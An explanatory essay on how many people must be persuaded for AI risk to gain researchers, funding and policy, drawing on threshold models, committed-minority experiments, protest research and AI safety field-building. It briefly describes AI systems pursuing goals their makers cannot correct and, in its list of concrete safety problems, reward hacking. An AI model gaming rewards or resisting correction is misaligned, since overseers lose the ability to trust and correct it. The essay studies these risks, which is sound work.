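# How many people must be persuaded before AI risk gains researchers, funding and policy

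## What counts as persuading enough people

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, including human extinction or the lasting loss of human control. Several companies are openly trying to build systems more capable than people at almost every task. Engineers train these systems instead of writing out their behavior line by line, and nobody can yet examine a finished one and confidently predict how it will act in every situation. Those who worry mostly fear that an AI will pursue goals its makers did not intend and can no longer correct, or that a person will use a capable AI to, say, engineer a pandemic. AI that speeds up AI research would leave less time to prevent either. Many informed people disagree. The head of the French think tank CeSIA argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (July 2026) that catastrophe is plausibly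 only a few years away, but counts the AI researcher Yann LeCun and many economists among the smart people on the other side.

For years few people believed in AI risk, and the standard for "enough" support kept changing. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander recalled that around 2007 the usual response was to come back when anyone besides internet crackpots believed it. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and hundreds of academics and investors said they were concerned, the response became that none of them were experts in the field. Alexander presents this as skeptics changing the test, but the groups also differ in what they can do once persuaded. Investors can fund research, but it takes computer scientists to vouch for the technical argument and legislators to pass laws.

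### Research, money and policy

AI risk gains researchers more or less one at a time. A scientist who thinks the problem is serious can start working on it, given a salary and a tolerant employer, whatever the rest of the profession thinks. Alexander noticed that even the skeptics seemed content to have "a couple of bright people" begin on preliminary parts of the problem, a remark that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reproduced in *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*. The skeptics' objection was to a ban on AI research.

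Funding depends on large donors, foundations, companies and government agencies. Persuading a few of them can be enough, because a rich donor does not need the other donors to agree.

Policy traction is harder. It means moving an issue from discussion to formal proposals, and then to binding rules or public spending. Lawmakers, officials and heads of government decide whether that happens, as do company heads where the rules are voluntary. Some of these people are veto points, meaning that their refusal is enough to stop a decision. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) starts from the fact that governments have limited attention and resources, so only some problems reach the agenda, and some of those never become policy. For example, the American government's AI Action Plan mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous pathogen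 by mail, but in July 2026 the head of CeSIA was still complaining that screening was not mandatory. A law that passes also needs an office willing to enforce it, so the people in that office must be persuaded too.

Policy can also advance without much persuasion. *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, published in the AI publication Transformer, suggests taking officials' interest in AI risk as fixed and looking for measures that also serve their other goals. For example, a government that backs AI-assisted vaccine development for economic growth may also end up better protected against an engineered pathogen.

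The people who make these decisions are elites, meaning those whose positions let them decide or strongly shape outcomes, such as leading scientists, large donors, officials, lawmakers, company heads and prominent journalists. For policy, the head of CeSIA estimates that about 100 people worldwide set the direction and about 1,000 more surround them, including staffers, cabinet advisers, think-tank researchers and top journalists. This is a rough guess by one advocate, who allows that the outer layer might be 10,000 for those who cannot get near the top.

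### Two tests that give different numbers

The attention threshold is the absolute number of people who must take a problem seriously for work on it to start and continue. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson told AI Impacts that it was the wrong time for a large effort on AI risk. He has suggested a threshold of 10 to 100 people. Scientists who think the work is pointless do not count against this number, even if they outnumber the people doing it ten to one, unless they also control those people's salaries.

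A majority of those who care is more than half of the people who would act on an issue, however small a share of the population they are. Political scientists use the term "issue public" for people who care enough about an issue to follow it and to vote, donate or protest over it. Opponents count as much as supporters, but people who have an opinion and would never act on it are excluded.

Suppose 2% of adults in a country of 100 million adults would act on AI risk, and they split 60 to 40 in favor of strict rules. The winning side is then 1.2% of adults. A research field in the same country might need only 100 people. A pollster there might find that 70% of adults agree with strict rules but almost none of them intend to do anything about it.

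| Hypothetical group | People | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who keep a field going | 100 | 0.0001% |
| Issue public | 2,000,000 | 2% |
| Those in it who favor strict rules | 1,200,000 | 1.2% |
| Those in it who oppose them | 800,000 | 0.8% |
| Adults who agree with strict rules in a poll | 70,000,000 | 70% |

The winning side is 12,000 times the size of the research field, and the poll majority is more than 58 times the size of the winning side. So there is no single number of people who must be persuaded, even in a country this simple.

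Different events also change each number. Suppose 500,000 people who already disliked strict rules start to care about them, perhaps after an industry campaign claiming that their jobs are at stake. Opponents now number 1.3 million, while supporters still number 1.2 million. Most of those who care now oppose strict rules, although nobody has changed their mind. The poll still shows 70% agreement, and the research field carries on as before. Even before this change, 70% agreement in the poll didn't guarantee a majority among the issue public, since the 30 million who disagree could easily supply most of the 2 million who act.

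The arithmetic overstates the larger side's advantage because it counts everyone who acts equally and counts the side with more people as the winner. In practice, an issue public of 1.2 million can lose to one committee chair. The arithmetic is also unrelated to tipping points, the minority sizes above which a view spreads to most of a group. Experimenters have measured those in laboratory groups.

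### Hearing, believing, ranking, acting

Hearing about a problem, believing it is real, considering it important and acting on it are separate steps, and a person can stop at any of them. Surveys often measure only one. Support is the share of people who agree with a statement or policy when asked. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, such as rent or health care. Asking about AI brings it to the respondent's mind, so one poll can show high concern about AI while AI hardly appears in another that asks people to name the country's main problems.

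Policymakers go through something similar. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of CeSIA sorts them into four levels: aware that serious people see a big problem, convinced of it, actively pushing for safety, and pushing for it even when they have something to lose or must act alone. By this count, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), and roughly three belonged at the top level. Public discussion is a loose sign of belief, and the sorting is one person's judgment. Even so, counting all 40 as top-level supporters would overstate that group by a factor of about 13.

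People can also be interested in AI without being interested in AI risk. CeSIA searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance. The string "cyber" appeared in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A word search misses submissions that express the same worry in other terms, so the true figure for loss of control must be higher. But most of these organizations, which cared enough about governing AI to write to the UN, had other dangers in mind.

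The best measurements of the gap between belief and action come from older protest movements. In the 1980s, a Dutch campaign opposed the deployment of American cruise missiles. The textbook chapter *Micromobilization* reports that 74% of the people in one sample opposed the missiles and 4% took part in a large demonstration against them, or about one opponent in 18. The researchers, Klandermans and Oegema, divided the path to the demonstration into four steps. A person had to sympathize with the movement, be the target of a recruitment attempt, become motivated to go, and overcome obstacles such as illness or work. The campaign could lose people at each step. Movement scholars therefore treat winning agreement ("consensus mobilization") and getting people to take part ("action mobilization") as separate jobs.

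After the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, local residents formed a group to keep the plant shut and monitor the cleanup. Only 13% of the residents who agreed with those goals took part in its activities. When researchers asked the others why, 26% said they hadn't known the group existed, 18% mentioned family or personal preoccupations, and 8% said nobody had invited them. Only 4% denied that the problem was serious. Better arguments about nuclear safety would therefore have reached very few of these people, but an invitation might have reached the third who hadn't known about the group or hadn't been asked to join.

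What organizers ask people to do also matters. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, cites surveys of 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010 in which 25 to 26% of people had signed a petition in the past year and 6 to 7% had joined a lawful demonstration. He writes that even mass mobilization rarely involves more than a few percent of a population. Signing a petition takes little effort, but some people who intend to sign never do. Of the Dutch who said they would sign a petition against the missiles, 18.2% changed their minds within months and 14.8% of the rest never signed, so about 70 in every 100 did.

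The number of people who believe in a cause is a poor guide to the number who will act, because the proportion of believers who act depends on things other than belief. In their research review *The social psychology of protest*, van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2013) note that grievances are common but protest is rare. One of the stronger predictors of who protests is whether people expect protest to work, which depends partly on how many others they think will come. If enough people stay home because they expect a low turnout, turnout will be low. Two countries with identical polls could therefore have protests of very different sizes.

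Jobs that need only a few committed people work differently from mass action. Klandermans notes that a movement needs only so many long-term activists, and that those who serve know they are giving everyone else a free ride but do it because they think nobody else will. Early research on a neglected problem is probably somewhat similar, since some researchers enter a field because it is empty, whereas potential marchers have a reason to stay home when they expect low turnout. If so, this is another reason the attention threshold can be so low while mass action remains so difficult.

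Elites may convert at much higher rates, though the evidence is thin. Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 supported its campaign on extinction risk, superintelligence and binding regulation. That is around three in four, against one in 18 for the Dutch demonstration. But the figures come from the campaign itself, and lawmakers who accept a briefing are probably more open to the subject than those who don't. Supporting a campaign is also a much smaller commitment for a politician than fighting for a bill.

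### A few decision-makers or a mass public

Advocates disagree about where to spend their effort. One camp wants to persuade the few people who make the decisions. CeSIA estimates that a majority of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, so the first conversations should be worth a lot. Experts can also revise their advice, whereas a movement's followers tend to treat a change of goal as betrayal. In September 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht pointed out in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would by then have been stuck with a demand that no longer made sense. Related popular causes, such as anger at technology companies, can also take over a movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders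 with contributions to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Act, but it also reports that President Trump rescinded the order and that the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. Briefing politicians has also become harder because many now believe they already understand AI, as Leicht describes in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*.

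The case for persuading the general public starts from those setbacks. Ruthenis, in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025), argues that researchers, American officials and heavy internet users have mostly made up their minds, and that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject and are hearing the argument for the first time. Most voters fit that description. They also far outnumber the other groups, and politicians need their votes. One reply to the post counters that machine-learning researchers revise their views all the time. But advocates have hardly tried persuading the public. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026) contrasts the many technical and policy papers on AI safety with the few books and films for a lay audience. A network of pro-AI political committees also announced in August 2025 that it had more than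 $100 million to spend on elections, and against that much money a few good briefings may not be enough to keep a politician's vote.

Both camps want the public on their side. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Leicht gives popular opposition much of the credit. He objects to organizing that opposition with money from AI safety donors. Senators took it seriously as a sign of what ordinary voters felt, he argues, and would discount it if it looked manufactured. Ruthenis doubts that ordinary voters feel much opposition. In this account, most people think AI means chatbots and won't put pressure on anyone until somebody tells them it is more than that.

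## How large a minority can change a group

Advocates who lack a majority often hope that a determined minority will be enough. People cite three figures for how large it must be: 10%, from a mathematical model; 25%, from an online naming game; and 3.5%, from a historical record of attempted revolutions. An older idea in sociology, that many people act only once enough others have, makes all three easier to judge.

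### Why near-identical crowds behave differently

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defined a person's threshold as the share of a group who must join something before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks. Thresholds range from 0%, for someone who would act even if no one else did, to 100%, for someone who would never join. The main example was a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but the model applies to any yes-or-no decision that depends on what others do, such as striking, voting or adopting a new technology.

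Let r be the share of the group that has joined so far. Let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution of thresholds. Everyone whose threshold is at or below r will be in by the next period, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

If 60% of a crowd has joined and 70% has a threshold of 60% or lower, 70% will have joined one period later. Growth stops when the share that has joined, r, equals F(r), the share with a threshold of r or lower, because nobody still waiting has a low enough threshold.

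Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, whose thresholds for joining a riot were 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 other rioters. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. In the formula, F(0) is 1%, F(1%) is 2% and F(2%) is 3%. F(r) stays one percentage point above r until r reaches 100%.

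If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody joins. F(1%) is 1%, so the riot ends with one person. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. The second crowd is still close to a riot, because if one bystander joined for any reason, everybody else would follow.

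A more natural spread of thresholds gives equally abrupt results. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If they cluster tightly around the average, only a few people riot. As the spread widens, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. The average threshold is still 25, so a poll of average willingness would not show the change.

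Chance and friendship also affect whether a riot spreads. If crowds of 100 form at random in a large city with evenly spread thresholds, about 37% of them will contain nobody willing to start. Another 14% will contain one starter but nobody with a threshold of 1%, so just over half of the crowds will produce at most one rioter. Friendship can lead someone to join sooner. A person who will join only when half the crowd is rioting might see 48 rioters out of 100. If friends count double, and 15 of this person's 20 friends are rioting, the share feels like 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Friendships can also stop a riot. In most of Granovetter's simulations with friendships, the most common outcome for the crowd with evenly spread thresholds was one rioter instead of 100.

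This model gives no general percentage. In the first crowd, one person in 100 is enough to get everyone else to join. But if 30 people in a crowd of 100 act without waiting for others, and the rest wait until 40 have acted, nobody joins the 30.

### Views that people hide

The economist Timur Kuran applied similar reasoning to opinions. In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's view in public because the real one would bring disapproval or worse. People who do this wait to give their real view until enough others have spoken.

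Suppose 60 of 100 legislators privately think AI risk is serious. One will say so unprompted, and two will say so after hearing two colleagues do it. The other 57 each need to hear a different number of colleagues, from three to 59. At first, only one legislator speaks. Then an alarming incident makes one of the two who needed to hear two colleagues willing to speak after hearing just one. Each new speaker prompts another, and soon all 60 are speaking. Public support appears to have risen from 1% to 60%, although nobody's private opinion has changed.

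This makes sudden changes understandable afterward but very hard to predict. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* explains that historical data on sudden social change can't identify which models would have predicted it, partly because nobody knows how well a norm matched people's real attitudes at the time. Researchers have therefore turned to laboratory experiments. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes a large one in which a group's preferences change gradually, so the experimenters can check a threshold model against choices they observe directly.

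Hidden agreement about AI risk is more likely among people with a reason to keep quiet, such as a legislator who fears looking foolish or an engineer whose employer is building the system. Ordinary people lose nothing by telling an anonymous pollster that AI worries them. But advocates can't count quiet colleagues as supporters, because people who disagree may also keep quiet.

### Ten percent in a model of conversation

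A committed minority is a group of people who keep advocating one position despite social pressure. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) calculates how large one must be to convert a simulated population. Each simulated person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, the computer picks a random speaker and a random listener from the speaker's contacts. The speaker voices an opinion, choosing at random if they hold both. If the listener already holds that opinion, both people keep only that one. If not, the listener adds it. Someone who believes B therefore holds both opinions after hearing A once, and drops B if they hear A again before hearing B.

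Everyone begins with B except the committed minority, who voice A and never change. Call their share of the population p. Among the rest, let a be the share who hold only A, b the share who hold only B and m the share who hold both. In a very large population where anyone can talk to anyone, b changes at the rate

m² + mb − ab − pb

The first two terms represent people with mixed views who return to B after talking to one another or to someone who holds B. The last two represent B holders who begin to doubt after listening to a convert or a committed person. At the start there are no converts, so only committed people can cause doubt. If there are few of them, most doubters soon talk to a B holder and return to B.

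The two movements can balance only while p is below 9.79%. Just under that level, about 65% of the population still hold only B, but just over it nobody does. If the committed minority grew slowly, B would therefore keep a solid majority until shortly before it collapsed. In a finite population, a chance run of conversations will eventually convert everyone even when the minority is below the threshold, but the wait grows exponentially with population size. Above the threshold, it grows only logarithmically. Simulations in which each person had about ten contacts gave similar results.

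Xie and colleagues' result comes from a model, with no human participants. They recommend the model for cases where changing one's mind has few consequences or happens without deliberation, and a senator's position on regulating a major industry is unlikely to fit either description. They mention the American civil rights movement as a precedent because it began shortly after Black Americans passed 10% of the population, but this compares all Black Americans with a group of full-time campaigners. The threshold also depends on the model's assumptions. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review of such models, also reports a figure near 10% in a very different model, but a range of 10% to 40% when some people are more committed than others.

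Organized opponents change the result more. Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, also gave a committed group to B, the opinion everyone else started with. In one simulated network of 200 people with an average of six contacts each, 10% of the population was committed to each side. After 2,500 steps, B was still dominant, and converts to A made up only about 5% of the population. When the researchers raised A's committed group to 12.5%, the network switched to A within 250 steps.

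A committed minority of 10% can win when nobody is committed to opposing it, but fail against an equal minority that defends what most people already think. When both sides have committed people, a small advantage in their numbers can decide which view wins, but only up to a point. If each side has a committed share p, a majority for A and a majority for B can both be stable only while 1 − 6p − p² is zero or more, which holds up to p = √10 − 3, or about 16.23%. Once either side's committed share passes that level, the tipping point disappears, and each extra campaigner wins a few more people without triggering a collapse. Neither side ever converts everyone while both have committed people. Xie and colleagues suggested that American disagreement over climate change might be a deadlock of this kind.

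### Twenty-five percent in a naming game

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on 194 people recruited online and placed in 10 groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw a picture of the same face. In each round, the software paired the members at random, and both members of a pair typed a name for the face without seeing the other's choice. Players gained 10 cents for a match and lost 10 cents for a mismatch, although nobody's total could fall below zero (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018, *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*). They learned only what their own partner had typed and did not know how large the group was.

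Each group soon settled on one name. Then planted members, whom the others could not tell apart from ordinary players, all began typing the same new name and kept doing so. In five groups, the planted members made up less than 25% of the total, and on average 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the planted members made up 25% to 31% of the total, and between 72% and 100% of the ordinary players adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra planted member made the difference between failure and success.

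The largest minority that failed to change its group was 21% of the group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. With only ten groups, the experiment can't show where between those figures the threshold lies. The researchers' model puts it at about 24% for large populations.

The difference between 10% and 25% comes mainly from how people decide. The model behind the experiment is the same as Xie and colleagues' 10% model, except for the rule that ordinary people follow. In the 10% model, hearing A twice in a row is enough to convert someone, while in the 25% model people use whichever name they have heard most often in their last 12 conversations, a memory length the researchers estimated from how players behaved.

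Suppose 10% of a group is committed to A and everyone else still says B. The chance that two conversations in a row are both with committed people is 1 in 100. The chance that at least seven of the last 12 were with committed people is about 1 in 20,000, rising to about 1 in 70 if the committed share is 25%. It therefore takes a much larger minority to sway people who wait for a majority of recent evidence. Players had good reason to wait, because switching too early cost them money.

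Other changes to the rule move the threshold further. The minority still has to be larger than 10% when simulated people remember only their last four conversations, and it has to be about 40% when they remember 100. Less than 10% is enough if people like the new name twice as much as the old one. A minority can still win if they like the old name twice as much, but it has to be larger than 25%. Centola and colleagues say they do not expect the 25% threshold to be universal.

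The players in the experiment wanted only to agree with their next partner and didn't care which name won. No player would lose a job if "Mary" replaced the old name, and nobody was trying to defend the old one. More recent work has mostly applied the idea in new models. *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025), for example, adds a committed minority to a simulation that links human behavior with the climate. This extends the theory but doesn't test the threshold on people again.

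### Three and a half percent of a country

The 3.5% figure refers to people protesting in the street. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 in which people tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), a campaign had to involve at least 1,000 people to be included, and it succeeded if it reached its goal within a year of its peak without material aid from abroad. Chenoweth and Stephan left out the American civil rights movement because it sought reform, and they classed Indian independence as only a partial success because the British took more than a year to leave. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones.

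Chenoweth measured participation by the size of each campaign's largest single event. According to the Commons Library, a website for activists, this was usually a mass demonstration or, for armed campaigns, the highest number of fighters. The measure left out people who came only to smaller events or helped in other ways. In the original data, no campaign failed after its peak event drew 3.5% of the population. Chenoweth presented the result in a 2013 talk, and activists around the world adopted it.

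The rule has weakened since then. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024, first released in 2020) reports that the 2011–2014 uprising in Bahrain drew more than 6% of the population at its peak and still failed decisively. Saudi Arabia had sent troops to help the government. Brunei is a second exception, so reaching 3.5% does not guarantee success. It is not necessary either, since most successful nonviolent movements never reached it.

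It is also unclear how much the crowds caused the victories. By Granovetter's logic, people join more readily when a campaign already looks likely to win, so a huge crowd may partly be a sign that the government is losing control. Chenoweth says organization, momentum and leadership are probably about as important as numbers, and are often why so many people joined. The political scientist Alexei Anisin has also criticized the dataset, arguing that it leaves out failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent ones, which would make nonviolence look more effective than it is. Chenoweth and colleagues have since enlarged it, and *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* counts 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019.

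When 3.5% of a population joins a protest, a much larger share usually supports the cause. In the Dutch missile campaign, about one in 18 opponents of the missiles went to the demonstration. At that rate, about 65% of the population would have to agree with a cause for 3.5% to turn out. Chenoweth also regards protesters as the visible part of much broader support, and warns that reaching 3.5% without building that support does not guarantee success.

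Large crowds work partly by persuading people close to the government to change sides. In Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on protesters, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. Governments have since learned to purge officers whose loyalty they doubt and to borrow forces from abroad. Harvard Magazine reports that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from 65% in the 1990s to below 34% after 2010. Chenoweth, Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking recently found that campaigns with very few participants can set off a cascade of defections by targeting carefully chosen members of the elite.

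The historical campaigns also weren't aiming for 3.5%, because nobody had proposed that target yet. Chenoweth cautions that the rule may not hold for movements that set out to reach it. Organizers of protests against President Trump in April 2025 named 3.5% as their goal, which in the United States means nearly 12 million people. The "No Kings" protests against him that October drew almost 7 million, or about 2%. A year later, *A quieter No Kings Day sends protesters to the polls* (Froomkin, 2026) described a fourth day of protest that was vastly smaller than the first three. Its organizers had designed more than 3,000 events to get people to vote early instead of filling the streets. By the organizers' account, early voting was up 51% on the previous midterms in zip codes that hosted an event and about 32% nationally, though people in those zip codes may have been keener to vote anyway.

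### AI protests so far

AI protest groups are far smaller than 3.5% of any country's population. PauseAI campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI until developers can do it safely and under democratic control. Its British branch helped organize a march past technology offices in London in February 2026. About 300 people came, and *One year of PauseAI UK* calls it the largest protest to focus exclusively on the risks of AI. In Britain, 3.5% of the population would be about 2.4 million people, 8,000 times as many as came to the march.

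Even those 300 had not all come for the same reason. Equal numbers came from PauseAI and from Pull the Plug, a group concerned with harms that AI already causes. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that marchers hadn't been following the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that filled the week's headlines. This is partly good news for the organizers, because their invitation reached people who don't normally follow AI policy.

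PauseAI UK has published a hopeful scenario in which protests double in size every seven months until a million people, about 1.4% of the British population, march on Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations on a global pause. A reader who quoted *One year of PauseAI UK* questioned whether that growth would come in time. Growing from 300 protesters to a million takes nearly 12 doublings, which would put the march around the end of 2032. By February 2029, the same growth would produce a crowd of about 10,600. Protests could grow faster after a shocking incident, which would lower many people's thresholds for joining at once, but the record of AI protests so far does not establish a steady seven-month doubling.

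PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says that most people already want AI to slow down, and that competition between companies and between countries is one reason it hasn't. PauseAI does not claim that public opinion is the main obstacle. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* sets the nearer goal of an organized constituency. The group has spent about $600,000 since 2023 and has thousands of supporters and volunteers in more than 15 countries. If the aim is to make people who already agree more active, the relevant number is the majority of those who care, which none of the three percentages measures.

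### Whether the percentages apply to laws and research

Turning the percentages into people shows how much depends on the choice of group.

| Group | Size | 3.5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | 535 | not applicable | 54 | 134 |
| Hypothetical research field | 10,000 | not applicable | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| UK population | about 69 million | 2.4 million | 6.9 million | 17 million |
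| US population | about 340 million | 12 million | 34 million | 85 million |

The tipping-point figures are relevant only if the aim is to change what the whole field treats as normal. They don't apply to a research program, because the attention threshold does not depend on the size of the field. The naming game is a fair comparison for some norms. Whether scientists discuss AI risk openly at a conference, or expect a paper on a new model to include safety tests, depends a lot on what they think their colleagues expect. But scientists also care whether a claim is true, and a company may save money by skipping the tests, so behavior may differ from the naming game, where only agreement was at stake.

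The models fit lawmaking less well, because a bill needs enough votes at each stage rather than everyone's agreement, however many people have been persuaded in private. Ten percent of Congress is 54 members. Of the members CeSIA counted, only about three, or 0.6% of Congress, would push for safety even if it hurt them, which comes close to what Xie and colleagues mean by committed. Even 54 members could not pass a bill, but they might get one written or trade their votes for a hearing.

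The models also give every person the same influence. Opponents of AI regulation include companies with large budgets, and the network of political committees with more than $100 million can pay for advertising that reaches millions of people. Xie and colleagues left advertising and public demonstrations out of their model. A committed minority also doesn't have to be sincere. Centola and colleagues cite research on the Chinese government's use of paid commenters to steer online discussion away from complaints and toward national pride. An industry can also create a committed minority cheaply by hiring people to repeat its position.

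The 3.5% figure comes from campaigns with real opponents, some of them armed, which makes it more realistic in that respect, but those campaigns had very different goals. A campaign that brought down a dictator had achieved what Chenoweth measured, whereas a law on AI needs drafting, votes, money and years of enforcement. According to the Commons Library, Chenoweth has warned that the figure may not apply to reform movements. The social movement scholar Kyle Matthews made the same objection to the climate group Extinction Rebellion, which had used research on overthrowing autocrats to plan protests in a liberal democracy. Even if a campaign for a global pause succeeded in one country, developers elsewhere could continue.

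Granovetter's model is more useful here than any of the percentages because it focuses on who would act next. If three members of Congress are willing to take risks over AI, an advocate needs to find a fourth who would act once three others have. Persuading 50 members who would act only after 100 colleagues had done so would not change anything yet. Protest organizers face the same problem with larger numbers of people, and nobody has measured how many others must act before each member of Congress or potential protester would join them.

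## How many researchers it takes to start a field

Scientists, like Granovetter's rioters, look at what others are doing before they join in. A young researcher who moves to an unpopular topic may struggle to publish, win grants or find a permanent job. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) asked under what social conditions people take that risk and succeed. They listed what the researchers in a new field must have, but did not say how many it needs. Their list helps explain how AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, could start with a few dozen people.

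### What a new field needs besides people

Frickel and Gross define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a line of research "in the face of resistance from others" in the same community. They compared past movements, including failed ones, and concluded that four things help a movement succeed: discontent among high-status scholars, access to jobs and money, places to meet recruits, and a way of presenting its ideas that fits what the discipline already cares about.

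High-status scholars matter because they are secure enough to attack the main direction of their field, while younger ones often depend on the people they would be criticizing. AI safety began without such allies in computer science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, worked outside universities. Nick Bostrom, who popularized the idea of an AI that destroys everything to make paperclips, was a philosopher. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded a center for the subject at Berkeley only in 2016. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes the AI professor David Krueger, who says most academics considered the alignment community "very fringe" until quite recently. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values.) This history is consistent with Frickel and Gross, who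 say only that high-status discontent makes a movement more likely. It suggests that outsiders can sustain a topic for about 15 years until prominent insiders take it up.

Frickel and Gross expected a movement to need secure university posts eventually, but AI safety found most of its jobs elsewhere. In the early 2010s, companies such as DeepMind gave researchers time and freedom to study alignment. Nonprofits hired others with money from a few donors. American federal agencies had little interest in the subject, and universities could not match the pay. An average computer science PhD student receives about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

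Recruits usually join a movement after long contact with people already in it, so Frickel and Gross looked for laboratories, conferences, retreats and departments where that could happen. AI safety relied more on the internet. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) traces the spread of its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction with helping to bring them in. Fellowships now do much of the recruiting. Garg's December 2026 survey, *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, examined the projects offered by four of them: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Most of the programs on cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) require neither a PhD nor publications in machine learning.

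The last condition concerns how a movement presents its ideas. Few computer scientists in 2010 could have built a career on preventing human extinction, because the problem offered nothing to program or measure. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* replaced it with five problems that did:

- An AI may damage things its instructions did not mention (negative side effects).
- It may find a way to score well without doing the task (reward hacking).
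- Its work may be too plentiful or too difficult for people to check (scalable oversight).
- It may do something dangerous while trying out new actions (safe exploration).
- It may fail in situations unlike those it trained on (robustness to distributional shift).

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) connect several of these problems to the older fears. For example, negative side effects are a small version of Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, and scalable oversight is a small version of supervising a superintelligence. A researcher could now work on reward hacking in a video game without believing that AI might kill everyone, so the field no longer had to convince people of AI risk to recruit them.

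*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the literature, finds that publications have grown since 2016, with much of the work on safe reinforcement learning (training by trial and error without dangerous errors). The timing is consistent with the new framing having helped, but the review attributes part of the growth to the spread of deep learning, which gave researchers more systems to worry about in the same years. Roytburg and Miller report the criticism that, under this framing, researchers came to treat alignment as something a benchmark can verify, which lets a company present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety.

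In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview published by MIRI, Muehlhauser (2014) asked Frickel who might use such research in practice. Frickel answered that the theory was still under development as a recipe for changing a field, and that the case studies behind it could not support general conclusions by themselves. The philosopher Daniel Little objected in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) that "general theory" was too grand a name for generalizations about helpful conditions, with little detail about how particular institutions produced change. The theory also does not assess whether a movement is right. Frickel and Gross explain why ideas win by looking at jobs, networks and alliances, so a mistaken field could meet all four conditions.

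### Hanson's case for 10 to 100 people

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Robin Hanson gave a figure of 10 to 100 people, but only for thinking abstractly about what might go wrong with future AI systems. He treated solving actual problems as a separate kind of work, which he thought people could hardly begin until they had a concrete system that could go wrong.

He did not want the number of researchers to fall to zero, because somebody has to know the subject fairly well to judge whether a larger effort is due. He thought "a dozen could be fine" for that. He could justify 100 if their work also advanced another subject, such as decision theory, the formal study of how to make choices.

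Hanson's two general reasons for waiting were that people will know more about the problem later and that money they save now will still be available then. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 setting up a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have had no idea how the weapons or the companies worked, and their field would have had to survive for nine centuries before anyone could use it. Engineers study accidents that have never happened by going through the design of a particular nuclear plant and asking what follows if a pipe bursts or a strut breaks, but in 2019 nobody had the design of a human-level AI to study this way.

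Hanson agreed that an early start would make sense if AI might, in any year, improve so suddenly that nobody had time to react. He thought such a jump unlikely because most innovation consists of many small improvements. As evidence, he pointed out that in every academic field the few most-cited papers receive only a small part of all citations, and he saw no reason to expect AI to be different.

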